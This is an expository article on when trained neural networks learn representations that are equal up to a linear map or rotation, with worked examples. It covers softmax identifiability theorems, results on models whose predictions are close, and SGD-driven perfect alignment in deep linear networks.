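Language models and image classifiers are usually trained to assign probabilities to possible outputs, such as the next word of a text or the label of a photograph. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and the outputs are varied enough, their final representations are equal up to a linear map. The theorem covers ordinary classifiers, the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and BERT, which predicts hidden words. Unlike the theorems on recovering latent variables, it requires no assumptions about how the data arose. But the predictions of trained models are only approximately equal, which guarantees much less about their representations.

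### The softmax output

The last layer before the output turns an input x into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, called the embedding. The model also stores a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of y given x is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

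This formula is the softmax. The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Consider a language model with two coordinates and a vocabulary of three words, with g(purrs) = (1, 0), g(growls) = (0, 1) and g(stops) = (0, 0). The table gives its embeddings of three contexts and the resulting probabilities.

| Context | Embedding | purrs | growls | stops |
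|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The dog | (0, 2) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The engine | (1, −2) | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

### Why equal predictions force a linear map

Let one model have embeddings f and unembeddings g, and let another have f′ and g′, also with M coordinates. Suppose that they give the same probability to every output for every input. Choose one output y₀ as a reference. In the ratio of two probabilities for the same input the denominators cancel, so

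$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

The left side is the log-odds of y against y₀. It is the same in both models, and therefore

$$f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

This is one equation about f(x) and f′(x) for each output y. Take M outputs y₁, …, y_M, and let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀). Let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. The M equations together are

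$$L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x).$$

If L and L′ are invertible, we can solve for f′(x):

$$f'(x)=A\,f(x),\qquad A=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}.$$

The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so a single matrix works for every input. This rules out the trivial linear matches that are possible with only a few inputs. The same argument with inputs and outputs exchanged shows that the unembeddings are also linearly related, apart from a shift.

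The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is the diversity condition. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state it in a form that only one of the two models has to satisfy. That model's unembedding differences must span all M dimensions, and so must its embedding differences. If L is invertible, f(x) is a linear function of f′(x). Since the values of f span all M dimensions, that function must be invertible, and therefore so must L′.

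### When there are too few outputs

The model must have at least M + 1 outputs, as in the classification theorem of Reizinger and colleagues. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, unlike many image classifiers, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its embeddings have on the order of a thousand coordinates.

The condition fails if we remove "growls" from the small vocabulary. The only remaining difference is g(purrs) − g(stops) = (1, 0), so the predictions depend only on the first coordinate of each context's embedding. We can then move "The engine" from (1, −2) to (1, 2), leaving the other two contexts at (2, 1) and (0, 2), without changing any prediction. But no linear map takes the old embeddings to the new ones, because a linear map that fixes (2, 1) and (0, 2) fixes every point in the plane. Even with thousands of contexts, the second coordinate could be any function of the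 text.

Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee diversity, because the unembeddings could all lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, since random initial weights violate it with probability zero. That argument applies only to an untrained network, but one can check a trained model by computing the rank of its unembedding differences.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved a version that doesn't require the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different widths. They project each embedding onto the directions that affect the model's predictions, and call the number of these directions the model's effective complexity. Two models with identical predictions have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map connects their projected embeddings. The theorem doesn't constrain the rest of each embedding.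 In the two-word example, the effective complexity is one, and the two versions of the model agree on the coordinate that affects predictions.

The theorem also implies that a wide language model and a narrow one can't make identical predictions if the wide model uses more directions than the narrow one has coordinates. When extra capacity improves the wide model's predictions, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to that pair of models.

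### What the linear map leaves open

Restore the three-word vocabulary and build a second model by tripling the first coordinate of every embedding and changing g(purrs) to (1/3, 0). "The cat" moves to (6, 1), "The dog" stays at (0, 2) and "The engine" moves to (3, −2). All the inner products between embeddings and unembeddings are unchanged (6 × 1/3 is still 2), and so is every probability in the table. The kernels, with rows in the order cat, dog, engine, are

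$$K=\begin{bmatrix}5&2&0\\2&4&-4\\0&-4&5\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{stretched}}=\begin{bmatrix}37&2&16\\2&4&-4\\16&-4&13\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the original model, "The cat" is 2.2 from "The dog" and 3.2 from "The engine". In the stretched model the distances are 6.1 and 4.2, so the nearest neighbour of "The cat" is now "The engine". The nearest neighbour of "The dog" changes in the same way. The nearest neighbour of "The cat" also changes when measured by angle, because its angle with "The engine" shrinks from 90 degrees to 43 and its angle with "The dog" grows from 63 to 81. CKA between the two representations is 0.66.

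The two models have the same loss on any text, so more data can't favour one over the other. Balestriero and LeCun interpret next-token prediction as a joint-embedding objective in which the logarithm of the softmax denominator prevents collapse. Stretching an axis of the embeddings and shrinking the unembeddings to compensate affects whitening but not this term. Two models can therefore make the same predictions without having the perfect alignment that Ziyin and Chuang define.

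Linear maps still preserve some structure. They take parallel lines to parallel lines, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in every model that the theorem connects to it. Similarly, if a flat boundary separates two sets of points in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the others. To explain why researchers keep finding such linear patterns in language models, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given pattern or none do.

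The conditions matter when diversity fails, because the free part of each embedding can then distort a parallelogram. Marconato and colleagues give an example of two models that make identical predictions, one of which has distorted parallelograms. In both models, a flat boundary can still separate English from non-English texts. The relevant definition sorts texts by whether the model's most likely next token is "yes" or "no" after the added question "Is the text written in English?" Because the two models make the same predictions, they must sort the texts the same way.

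### How linear the relation is in trained networks

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem with canonical correlation analysis, which gives a score of 1 when two representations are equal up to a linear map. They began with a problem that satisfies every assumption: points in a plane, 18 classes, a two-dimensional embedding, and labels generated by a network of the same design as the ones they trained. Two networks with different random starting weights reached a score of nearly 1 after about 4,000 training steps.

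They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to pick, from a set of candidates, the lower patch that belonged with a given upper patch. The score rose during training and was higher with more training data and with wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. This is some evidence for the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues, although the measure does not reflect unequal stretching.

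In a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last layers were much more strongly correlated with each other than any of three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, which applies only to the layer just before the softmax. But it isn't a clean test, because the models have different widths, which the basic theorem doesn't cover, and they differ in quality, so their predictions are not the same. Their last layers were therefore similar under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes.

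### Close predictions with unrelated representations

Nielsen and colleagues asked whether models with nearly equal predictions must have nearly equal representations. They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) weighted by p, where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. It is zero only when the models agree. It is also the natural choice for models trained with cross-entropy, because a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

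Two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have different embeddings. One construction gives every unembedding the same length ρ and places each embedding closest in angle to the unembedding of its most likely label. A second model permutes the unembeddings and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. As ρ grows, both models assign probability approaching 1 to the same labels, so the KL divergence between their predictions goes to zero. The embeddings don't change with ρ, so they remain as different as before.

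An example with four labels in a plane shows this. In the first model, the unembeddings for cat, dog, car and truck point east, north, west and south, and a photograph of each has an embedding of length one in the same direction as its label's unembedding. In the second model, dog and car swap directions.

| Length ρ | Probability of the right label, both models | KL divergence | Log-odds of dog against car for the cat photograph |
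|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.124 | 1 and −1 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 5 and −5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 10 and −10 |

The embeddings of cat and car are opposite in one model and at right angles in the other. Every linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's. The similarities between photographs also differ, with the cat closer to the dog than to the car in one model and closer to the car in the other.

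The last column shows how this is compatible with the theorem. The proof relies on log-odds, including those between two very unlikely labels. At ρ = 10, the models disagree completely about whether a cat looks more like a dog or a car. But they give both labels probabilities below 0.00005, and the KL divergence weights each disagreement by the label's probability. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a larger simulation of the same kind, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

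It follows that if each input has only one correct label, as in most image datasets, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. No model can reach the minimum in this case, because a softmax assigns a probability of exactly one only in the limit of infinitely long vectors. A theorem about models at the optimum therefore applies to no model in this case. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the result of Reizinger and colleagues on classifiers that recover latent variables has the same weakness.

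They also looked for the effect in real training by teaching several ResNet-18 networks, a standard image model, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs using embeddings of only two coordinates. Photographs with the same label formed clusters. Some pairs of clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but other pairs were not. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their canonical correlation was 0.55.

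This experiment shows that equal performance doesn't imply equal representations, but the two networks' predictions weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The two-dimensional embedding also forces the ten clusters into something like a ring, whose order is partly arbitrary. A wider embedding allows more freedom in how each pair of classes is placed, but with ten labels, an embedding with more than nine dimensions would fail the diversity condition.

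### A distance that gives a guarantee

Since the KL divergence neglects unlikely labels, Nielsen and colleagues defined the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts an unlikely label as much as a likely one. For each label, it divides each model's log-probability by the amount that the label's log-odds vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models' results varies across inputs. The distance is the largest of these values and the corresponding values with inputs and labels exchanged. It also includes small terms that compare the sizes of the variations. Making all the unembeddings longer doesn't shrink the distance, because the division cancels the length. In the simulation just described, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

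If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1. Nielsen and colleagues compute it after converting each embedding into log-odds, so that applying an invertible linear map to the embeddings doesn't change it. The guarantee is still only about equality up to a linear map, so it doesn't ensure that the models' kernels match.

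The bound is of little use for wide models because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. Even the two-coordinate networks trained on CIFAR-10 were too far apart for it to apply. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. In their experiments, dissimilarity grew more slowly with ε than the bound did, and it was still related to ε where the bound was uninformative.

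The same paper tests the effect of network width. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their direction from the origin, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. For each number of labels, they trained 20 networks at each of five widths from 16 to 256, always with a two-dimensional embedding, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other, by the new distance, and had more similar embeddings. The variation between pairs of networks also fell.

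This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues found on photographs. Wider networks do seem to learn more similar representations, but neither theorem requires this, since a network of any size can implement the permuted models. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the trend to the inductive biases of larger networks, meaning tendencies that come from the architecture and training rather than the loss. This is the simplicity argument again, supported by measurements on small problems.

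### Layers before the last

Researchers often study or reuse earlier layers, which the softmax theorem doesn't cover. In a deep network, several nonlinear layers separate these layers from the output. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers by allowing a tolerance. They call a representation ε-nearly identifiable up to rotation if, for any two exact minimisers of the loss, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift brings one representation to within ε of the other on essentially every input.

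Their main theorem assumes that the loss fixes the network's output function completely, as squared error does at the population optimum. It also assumes that the layers after the chosen one change small distances by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Mathematicians call such a function locally bi-Lipschitz. The representation is then nearly identifiable with

$$\varepsilon=c\,\sqrt{2L+L^{2}},$$

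where c doesn't depend on the model.

The expression under the root comes from a bound on how much distances can change between the two representations. Because the two networks have the same output function, we can map one representation to the other by going forward through the later layers of one network and backward through those of the other. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so both together change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². A map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion. If L = 0, the two representations are identical up to a rotation, reflection and shift.

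This rules out the stretched solutions that the earlier sections relied on. In the two-layer example with the matrix T, the original second layer multiplies every distance by about 1.4. The altered second layer multiplies distances by 4.7 in one direction and by 0.43 in another, so a bound close to one would exclude the altered layer.

The restriction has to be tight. With L = 0.01, which allows a distortion of 1%, the square root is 0.14, and with L = 0.1 it is 0.46. Halving the square root requires cutting L to about a quarter. It is doubtful that the later layers of a capable model meet the condition. A classifier gives nearly the same output for very different photographs of cats. If an earlier layer still keeps these photographs apart, the layers after it must shrink the distances between them almost to nothing, which makes L very large. Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation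 is that the assumption is hard to test, but they argue that common ways of stabilising training push networks towards preserving distances.

They could control the distortion in small networks. They trained pairs of autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an input and a decoder reconstructs it, on images of handwritten digits. Each decoder had three layers that preserved distances, each followed by a function that multiplies negative numbers by a slope α between 0 and 1. The distortion factor is at most 1/α³. With α = 1, the decoder is linear and preserves every distance, while with α = 0.9 the factor can reach 1.37. Pairs with less distortion had more similar representations, as the theorem predicts.

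They also compared pairs of larger pretrained models with the same design and training data. The errors below are average distances between the two models' representations after applying the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of models | Reordering of coordinates | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
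| Masked autoencoders (images) | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (image classification) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

If the two runs of the Pythia language models made identical predictions, the softmax theorem implies that the error in the last column would be zero. The actual error is 13% of the diameter. A rotation does almost as well as a general linear map, which is more surprising because the theorem allows any stretching. The two runs seem to have similar scales in most directions, and something other than the predictions must have determined those scales. For the masked autoencoders, which fill in missing parts of images, the error with a linear map is a third of the error with a rotation, so much of the difference between them is unequal stretching.

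Whitening both representations afterwards removes such stretching and leaves only a rotation or reflection between them. Nelson and colleagues also use independent component analysis to fix the rotation, which leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. They prove that a small initial error stays small under this procedure. Without comparing the two models, it recovered 25% of the improvement that the best rotation gives for the Pythia pair, and 59% for the masked autoencoders. However, whitening discards the lengths of the axes, which Kornblith and colleagues consider a meaningful part of the representation.

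This theory allows some tolerance in the representations, but both networks must still exactly minimise the average loss over the data distribution. Nelson and colleagues leave finite data and imperfect optimisation for later work, so their theorem doesn't resolve the question that Nielsen and colleagues raised.

### Language models short of the optimum

Two language models trained on the same kind of text become equal up to a linear map in the limit if their KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities goes to zero and three conditions hold. Every token must have some chance of coming next in every context, a softmax model of the given width must be able to express the true probabilities, and that model must satisfy the diversity condition. Both models' probabilities then approach the true ones in each context, so all the log-odds converge, and the rest of the proof applies as before.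 The construction with permuted labels does not rule this out, because both models' predictions there become more extreme as ρ grows, whereas here every token keeps some chance of coming next.

The difficulty is that a model has to be very near the limit. If a token has a true probability of one in a million and the model makes it ten times too small, the loss rises by only about 0.0000014, but the log-odds are wrong by 2.3, which is more than the difference between "purrs" and "stops" in the context "The cat". Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible. If ten tokens are plausible in some context, good predictions fix nine log-odds, and so at most nine directions of an embedding that may have thousands of coordinates. The other directions depend on the log-odds of tokens that almost never occur in that context, and errors in those log-odds have very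 little effect on the loss.

A model can reduce this freedom by generalising. It uses the same unembeddings in every context and the same weights to compute every embedding, so what it learns in contexts where many tokens are plausible affects the other contexts too. The Pythia result suggests that this works fairly well for two runs of one design, but no theorem here establishes that networks generalise this way. It is also uncertain whether a softmax of limited width can express the true probabilities of language. If it can't, there might be several equally good approximations with different predictions, and the theorem's premise would then fail even at the optimum.

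The theorem also needs both models to choose among the same outputs for the same inputs. Two language models that divide text into different tokens don't meet this condition, and neither do a language model and an image classifier. Linear identifiability can therefore support a claim about repeated training on one task, but it doesn't cover agreement between image models and text models, which is the more striking part of the Platonic hypothesis.

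Even training on the same task is not enough to make models agree on the distances between representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether these distances agree across runs, because it selects which invertible map the output layer has to undo. The paper's tests confirmed its main predictions in that model, but several of those predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

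## Stochastic gradient descent in deep linear networks

A deep linear network has infinitely many global minima that compute the same function through different representations. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) argues that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) removes nearly all of this freedom. SGD takes finite steps based on small batches of examples, which to a first approximation has the same effect as adding a small term to the loss. The paper proves that the global minima where this term is smallest all have the same kernel, up to scale. Ziyin and Chuang explain the proof step by step in the note that also defines perfect alignment.

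### The embedded deep linear network

The network is a stack of D trainable matrices between two fixed ones:

$$f(x)=M_{\text{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_2W_1\,M_{\text{in}}\,x.$$

Training changes the W's but not M_in and M_out, which can be any invertible matrices. The fixed matrices roughly model the layers before and after the stack in a larger network, so Ziyin and colleagues call this an embedded deep linear network. Its hidden layers are the intermediate results W₁M_in x, W₂W₁M_in x and so on, up to the input to W_D.

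The data start from an underlying input x with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_x, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The label is y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix, the true map, and ε is noise with mean zero and covariance Σ_ε, independent of x.

The network receives Zx instead of x, where Z is another invertible matrix. Two networks can have different Z's, to represent two kinds of data about the same thing, such as photographs and captions. This setup favors convergence because an invertible Z, unlike captioning, loses no information. Both networks must also predict the same labels.

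The loss is the squared distance between the output and the label. It is lowest when M_out W_D⋯W₁ M_in Z = V. The network then computes the true map, and only the noise contributes to the loss.

### The perfect alignment theorem

Suppose two embedded deep linear networks, A and B, learn from the same underlying data. They can have different depths, widths, fixed matrices, input transforms and starting weights. Both covariance matrices must be invertible, and every layer must be at least as wide as the rank of V, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Let h_A⁽ⁱ⁾(x) and h_B⁽ʲ⁾(x) be the outputs of the i-th hidden layer of A and the j-th hidden layer of B when each network receives its own view of x.

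If both networks are at a global minimum of the loss with the extra term, then in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero,

$$h_A^{(i)}(x)=c\,Q\,h_B^{(j)}(x)$$

for every input x and every choice of i and j. The number c is a positive constant and Q is a rotation or reflection. If the two layers have different widths, Q also moves the points from one space into the other without changing their distances. The kernels of the two layers are therefore equal up to scale, which is perfect alignment.

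The theorem also applies when A and B are the same network, so all the hidden layers of one network match each other. Every network that satisfies the conditions has the same kernel, so there cannot be separate groups of these networks that match only within their own group.

### What finite steps and noise add to the loss

The extra term comes from comparing gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version that moves continuously downhill. With the loss θ²/2, a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the weight to 0.9, while gradient flow over the same time moves it to 0.905. Gradient flow on the slightly steeper loss 0.525θ² moves it to 0.9003, which is much closer to the gradient descent result.

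Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that for any smooth loss L and learning rate η, the right correction to first order is (η/4)‖∇L‖², a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. In the example it is 0.025θ². Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding result for training on batches. If ℓ_B is the average loss on batch B, the modified loss is

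$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,S(\theta),\qquad S(\theta)=\mathbb E_B\,\|\nabla \ell_B(\theta)\|^2.$$

Ziyin and colleagues call F the entropic loss and the extra term an effective entropy. The name comes from an analogy with irreversible processes in physics. *Universal Phenomena, Irreversibility, and Thermodynamics in Deep Representation Learning* (Ziyin, 2025) illustrates it with one step downhill and then one back uphill. In the example above, the weight goes from 1 to 0.9 and back to 0.99, so the second step doesn't quite undo the first. Despite the name, training pushes this entropy down.

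Each batch gradient is the full gradient plus a sampling error, so S is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the error. At a global minimum of L the full gradient is zero, so S can differ between global minima only through the variance. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that the preference vanishes for full-batch training, which has no such variance. The preference would also vanish if the labels had no noise, because every example's gradient would then be zero at a global minimum.

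As η goes to zero, minimising F amounts to choosing, among the global minima of L, one with the smallest S. The note by Ziyin and Chuang omits the factor of 1/4, which makes no difference in this limit.

For a network with two trainable layers, no fixed matrices and batches of one example, S at a global minimum is

$$S=4\,\mathbb E\|\varepsilon\|^2\,\mathbb E\|h\|^2+4\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2\,\mathbb E\|W_2^{\top}\varepsilon\|^2,$$

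where h = W₁x is the hidden representation. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error coming back to it, so each term multiplies the size of a signal by the size of an error. Making h smaller reduces the first term. But W₂ must then grow to produce the same output, which magnifies the error coming back and increases the second term.

For example, suppose the true map is V = diag(4, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and both covariances are the identity matrix. All three networks below compute this map and have the lowest possible loss, 2.

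| W₁ | W₂ | Hidden kernel | Part of S from W₁ | Part of S from W₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 136 | 16 | 152 |
| diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(16, 1) | 16 | 136 | 152 |

A kernel of diag(4, 1) means the inner product between the representations of x and x′ is 4x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. The network in the middle row has the smallest S of any global minimum, and it is the only one of the three in which both layers contribute equally to S.

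### The balance condition

The general proof uses the same trade-off between adjacent layers. At a global minimum of L, it replaces W_i with e^{λT}W_i and W_{i+1} with W_{i+1}e^{−λT}, where T is any symmetric matrix and λ is a number. The matrix exponential e^{λT} stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, by an amount that depends on λ. Multiplying by e^{−λT} undoes this, so the product W_{i+1}W_i and L stay the same.

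The gradients do change. If we double one weight and halve the weight that follows it, the output becomes half as sensitive to the first weight and twice as sensitive to the second. For matrices, the gradient with respect to W_i is multiplied by e^{−λT} and the gradient with respect to W_{i+1} by e^{λT}. The extra term becomes

$$S(\lambda)=\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(e^{-2\lambda T}G_i\big)+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(e^{2\lambda T}G_{i+1}\big)+\text{constant},$$

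where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and

$$G_i=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{W_i}\ell\;\nabla_{W_i}\ell^{\top}\big],\qquad G_{i+1}=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{W_{i+1}}\ell^{\top}\;\nabla_{W_{i+1}}\ell\big].$$

Both G's have one row and one column for each neuron in the hidden layer between the two matrices. G_i describes the noise in the gradients of the weights coming into those neurons, and G_{i+1} describes the noise in the gradients of the weights going out of them.

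If the network already minimises S, then the slope of S(λ) at λ = 0 must be zero, which means that Tr[T(G_{i+1} − G_i)] = 0. This has to hold for every symmetric T, and that is possible only if

$$G_i=G_{i+1}.$$

This is the balance condition. It says that incoming and outgoing gradient noise must match for every neuron and for every pair of neurons.

The condition does not constrain rotations. If T is antisymmetric instead of symmetric, e^{λT} is a rotation, which changes neither the length of any gradient nor S. The extra term therefore determines how far a representation stretches in each direction but not its orientation, which is why the theorem establishes agreement only up to a rotation. Ziyin and colleagues also prove a more general result, that a continuous transformation of the weights leaves the entropic loss unchanged only if it preserves their overall length. According to *Thermodynamic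 Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), the force that irreversibility creates in other training algorithms also tends to break stretching symmetries and preserve rotations.

The balance condition also holds outside linear networks, wherever two matrices affect the loss only through their product, as the query and key matrices in an attention layer do. In a ReLU network, however, the exchange between layers works only one neuron at a time. Balance therefore fixes the scale of each neuron but doesn't constrain pairs of neurons, and the rest of the proof doesn't follow. Ziyin and colleagues note that a nonlinear network with small enough weights behaves approximately like a linear one. They infer that nonlinear networks learn universal representations to first order in the size of their weights, but trained networks need not have weights small enough for this approximation.

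### From balance to the kernel

To solve for the hidden layer, we need the gradients of the weight matrices on either side of it, W_i and W_{i+1}. Let u be the input to layer i and q the error backpropagated to the output of layer i + 1. Up to constant factors, the gradients are W_{i+1}ᵀquᵀ for W_i and q(W_iu)ᵀ for W_{i+1}.

Write u = Px, where P is the product of everything before layer i, including Z and M_in. At a global minimum the network's only error is the label noise, so q = Nᵀε up to a constant factor, where N is the product of everything after layer i + 1, including M_out. Since the noise is independent of x, we can average over the two separately. The balance condition becomes

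$$a\,W_{i+1}^{\top}N^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon N\,W_{i+1}=b\,W_iP\,\Sigma_x P^{\top}W_i^{\top},\qquad a=\mathbb E\|u\|^2,\quad b=\mathbb E\|q\|^2.$$

This looks complicated because it contains all the other layers. Ziyin and Chuang simplify it by grouping everything before the hidden layer into one matrix and everything after it into another:

$$A=W_iP\,\Sigma_x^{1/2},\qquad B=\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}N\,W_{i+1}.$$

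The requirement that the network compute the true map and the balance condition are now two short equations:

$$BA=\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}\,V\,\Sigma_x^{1/2},\qquad a\,B^{\top}B=b\,AA^{\top}.$$

The fixed matrices and the input transform matter only through their effect on the numbers a and b. The right side of the first equation contains only the true map and the two covariances, which both networks share. This is because S depends on the size of the signals and errors in the network, not directly on the size of the weights. If Z shrinks some direction of the input, the trainable layers can stretch it back, and S doesn't penalise the large weights this requires, except by changing the overall scale of the representation.

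A singular value decomposition solves the two equations. It writes the right side of the first equation as LΛRᵀ, where L and R have perpendicular columns of length one and Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. The solutions are

$$A=c\,O\,\Lambda^{1/2}R^{\top},\qquad B=\frac1c\,L\,\Lambda^{1/2}O^{\top},\qquad c^4=\frac ab.$$

Here O is any matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, and it contains the freedom to rotate the hidden layer.

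We can check that there are no other kernels without finding A itself. The two equations imply that (AᵀA)² equals a/b times the square of RΛRᵀ. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues has only one square root of the same kind, so AᵀA must be c²RΛRᵀ. The hidden representation of x is AΣ_x^{−1/2}x, which gives the kernel

$$K(x,x')=c^2\;x^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,R\Lambda R^{\top}\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,x'.$$

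Only c² depends on the network or the layer, so every hidden layer of every such network has this kernel up to scale, which proves the theorem.

Ziyin and colleagues also solve explicitly for all the weights. In their solution, the matrices between the first and last trainable layers just rotate and rescale the representation, and only the two outer layers reshape it. Extra depth therefore adds no new stages of processing, which makes the perfect match between different layers of one network less surprising.

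### The example with different inputs and depths

Return to V = diag(4, 1) with identity covariances. The singular values are 4 and 1, R is the identity, and the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=c^2\,(4x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')$$

for any invertible input transform. In a two-layer network without fixed matrices, Z affects only the scale, through c² = √(Tr(ZZᵀ)/2).

Suppose that one network receives x and another receives x with its second coordinate multiplied by 10. Inner products between the second network's inputs weight x₂ 100 times as heavily as x₁. At the minimum of S, the second network has W₁ = diag(5.33, 0.27) and W₂ = diag(0.75, 0.375), up to a rotation of the hidden layer. Its first layer shrinks the second input coordinate relative to the first, so the hidden representation is (5.33x₁, 2.67x₂). This representation stretches x₁ twice as much as x₂, as in the network that received x.

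The table gives the value of c² for four networks with no fixed matrices.

| Trainable layers | Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | x with second coordinate × 10 | 7.11 | none |
| 3 | x | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| 3 | x with second coordinate × 10 | 10.07 | 5.02 |

In all six hidden layers, the kernel is this number times diag(4, 1). Every pair of layers has a CKA of 1, even though the raw inputs have quite different kernels.

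The shared kernel depends on the label noise as well as on the inputs and the true map. Suppose V is the identity, so that both coordinates matter equally to the true map, but the noise has variance 16 in the first label and 1 in the second. The formula again gives a kernel proportional to diag(4, 1). The hidden layer stretches the first coordinate more only because its label is noisier. Such a kernel solves a problem about gradient noise and can hardly be called a model of reality in the sense of Huh and colleagues.

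### Does SGD reach the minimum?

The theorem describes the global minima of F as the learning rate goes to zero, but it doesn't prove that SGD reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang say that using the entropic loss lets them avoid solving the dynamics of SGD, and they suggest a proof of convergence as possible further work. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues also minimise the entropic loss, because they find the SGD dynamics of a closely related deep linear network difficult to solve. The claim in the note's abstract that two such networks "will become Perfectly Platonic" if trained with SGD is therefore stronger than what the proof establishes.

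Replacing SGD with F is an approximation. The derivation by Smith and colleagues describes the position of the weights after one pass through the data, averaged over all possible batch orders, rather than the path of a single run. It also assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small. Smith and colleagues call this assumption "an extreme approximation", since a pass usually contains many batches, and warn that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates. For full-batch training, Barrett and Dherin found experimentally that their approximation works for a range of learning rates that overlaps substantially with the range people use.

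Reducing the learning rate improves the approximation but also weakens the effect of the extra term. Each step moves the weights along the set of global minima by an amount proportional to η², so the number of steps needed to move a given distance grows like 1/η². Ziyin and Chuang therefore warn that the result depends on whether training settles before the learning rate goes to zero. If the learning rate goes to zero first, training becomes gradient flow and the extra term has no effect. The theorem covers the case where training settles at each learning rate before the rate is reduced.

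Some evidence suggests that SGD settles where the theory predicts. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled SGD as a continuous process with random noise. They proved that each stretching direction generally has a single point where the drift due to noise stops, and that the drift pushes the weights towards this point. Their proof of convergence needs further assumptions about how the point moves during training. In their matrix factorisation experiments, SGD ended at the predicted solution, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended an order of magnitude away from it.

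Xu, Beneventano and colleagues also tested a prediction about sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around a solution. A deep linear network has global minima of arbitrarily high sharpness, but all the minima of the entropic loss have the same sharpness. Runs of SGD that started with very different weight sizes converged to the same sharpness, close to the predicted value. Switching to full-batch training stopped the drift, as expected if sampling noise caused it.

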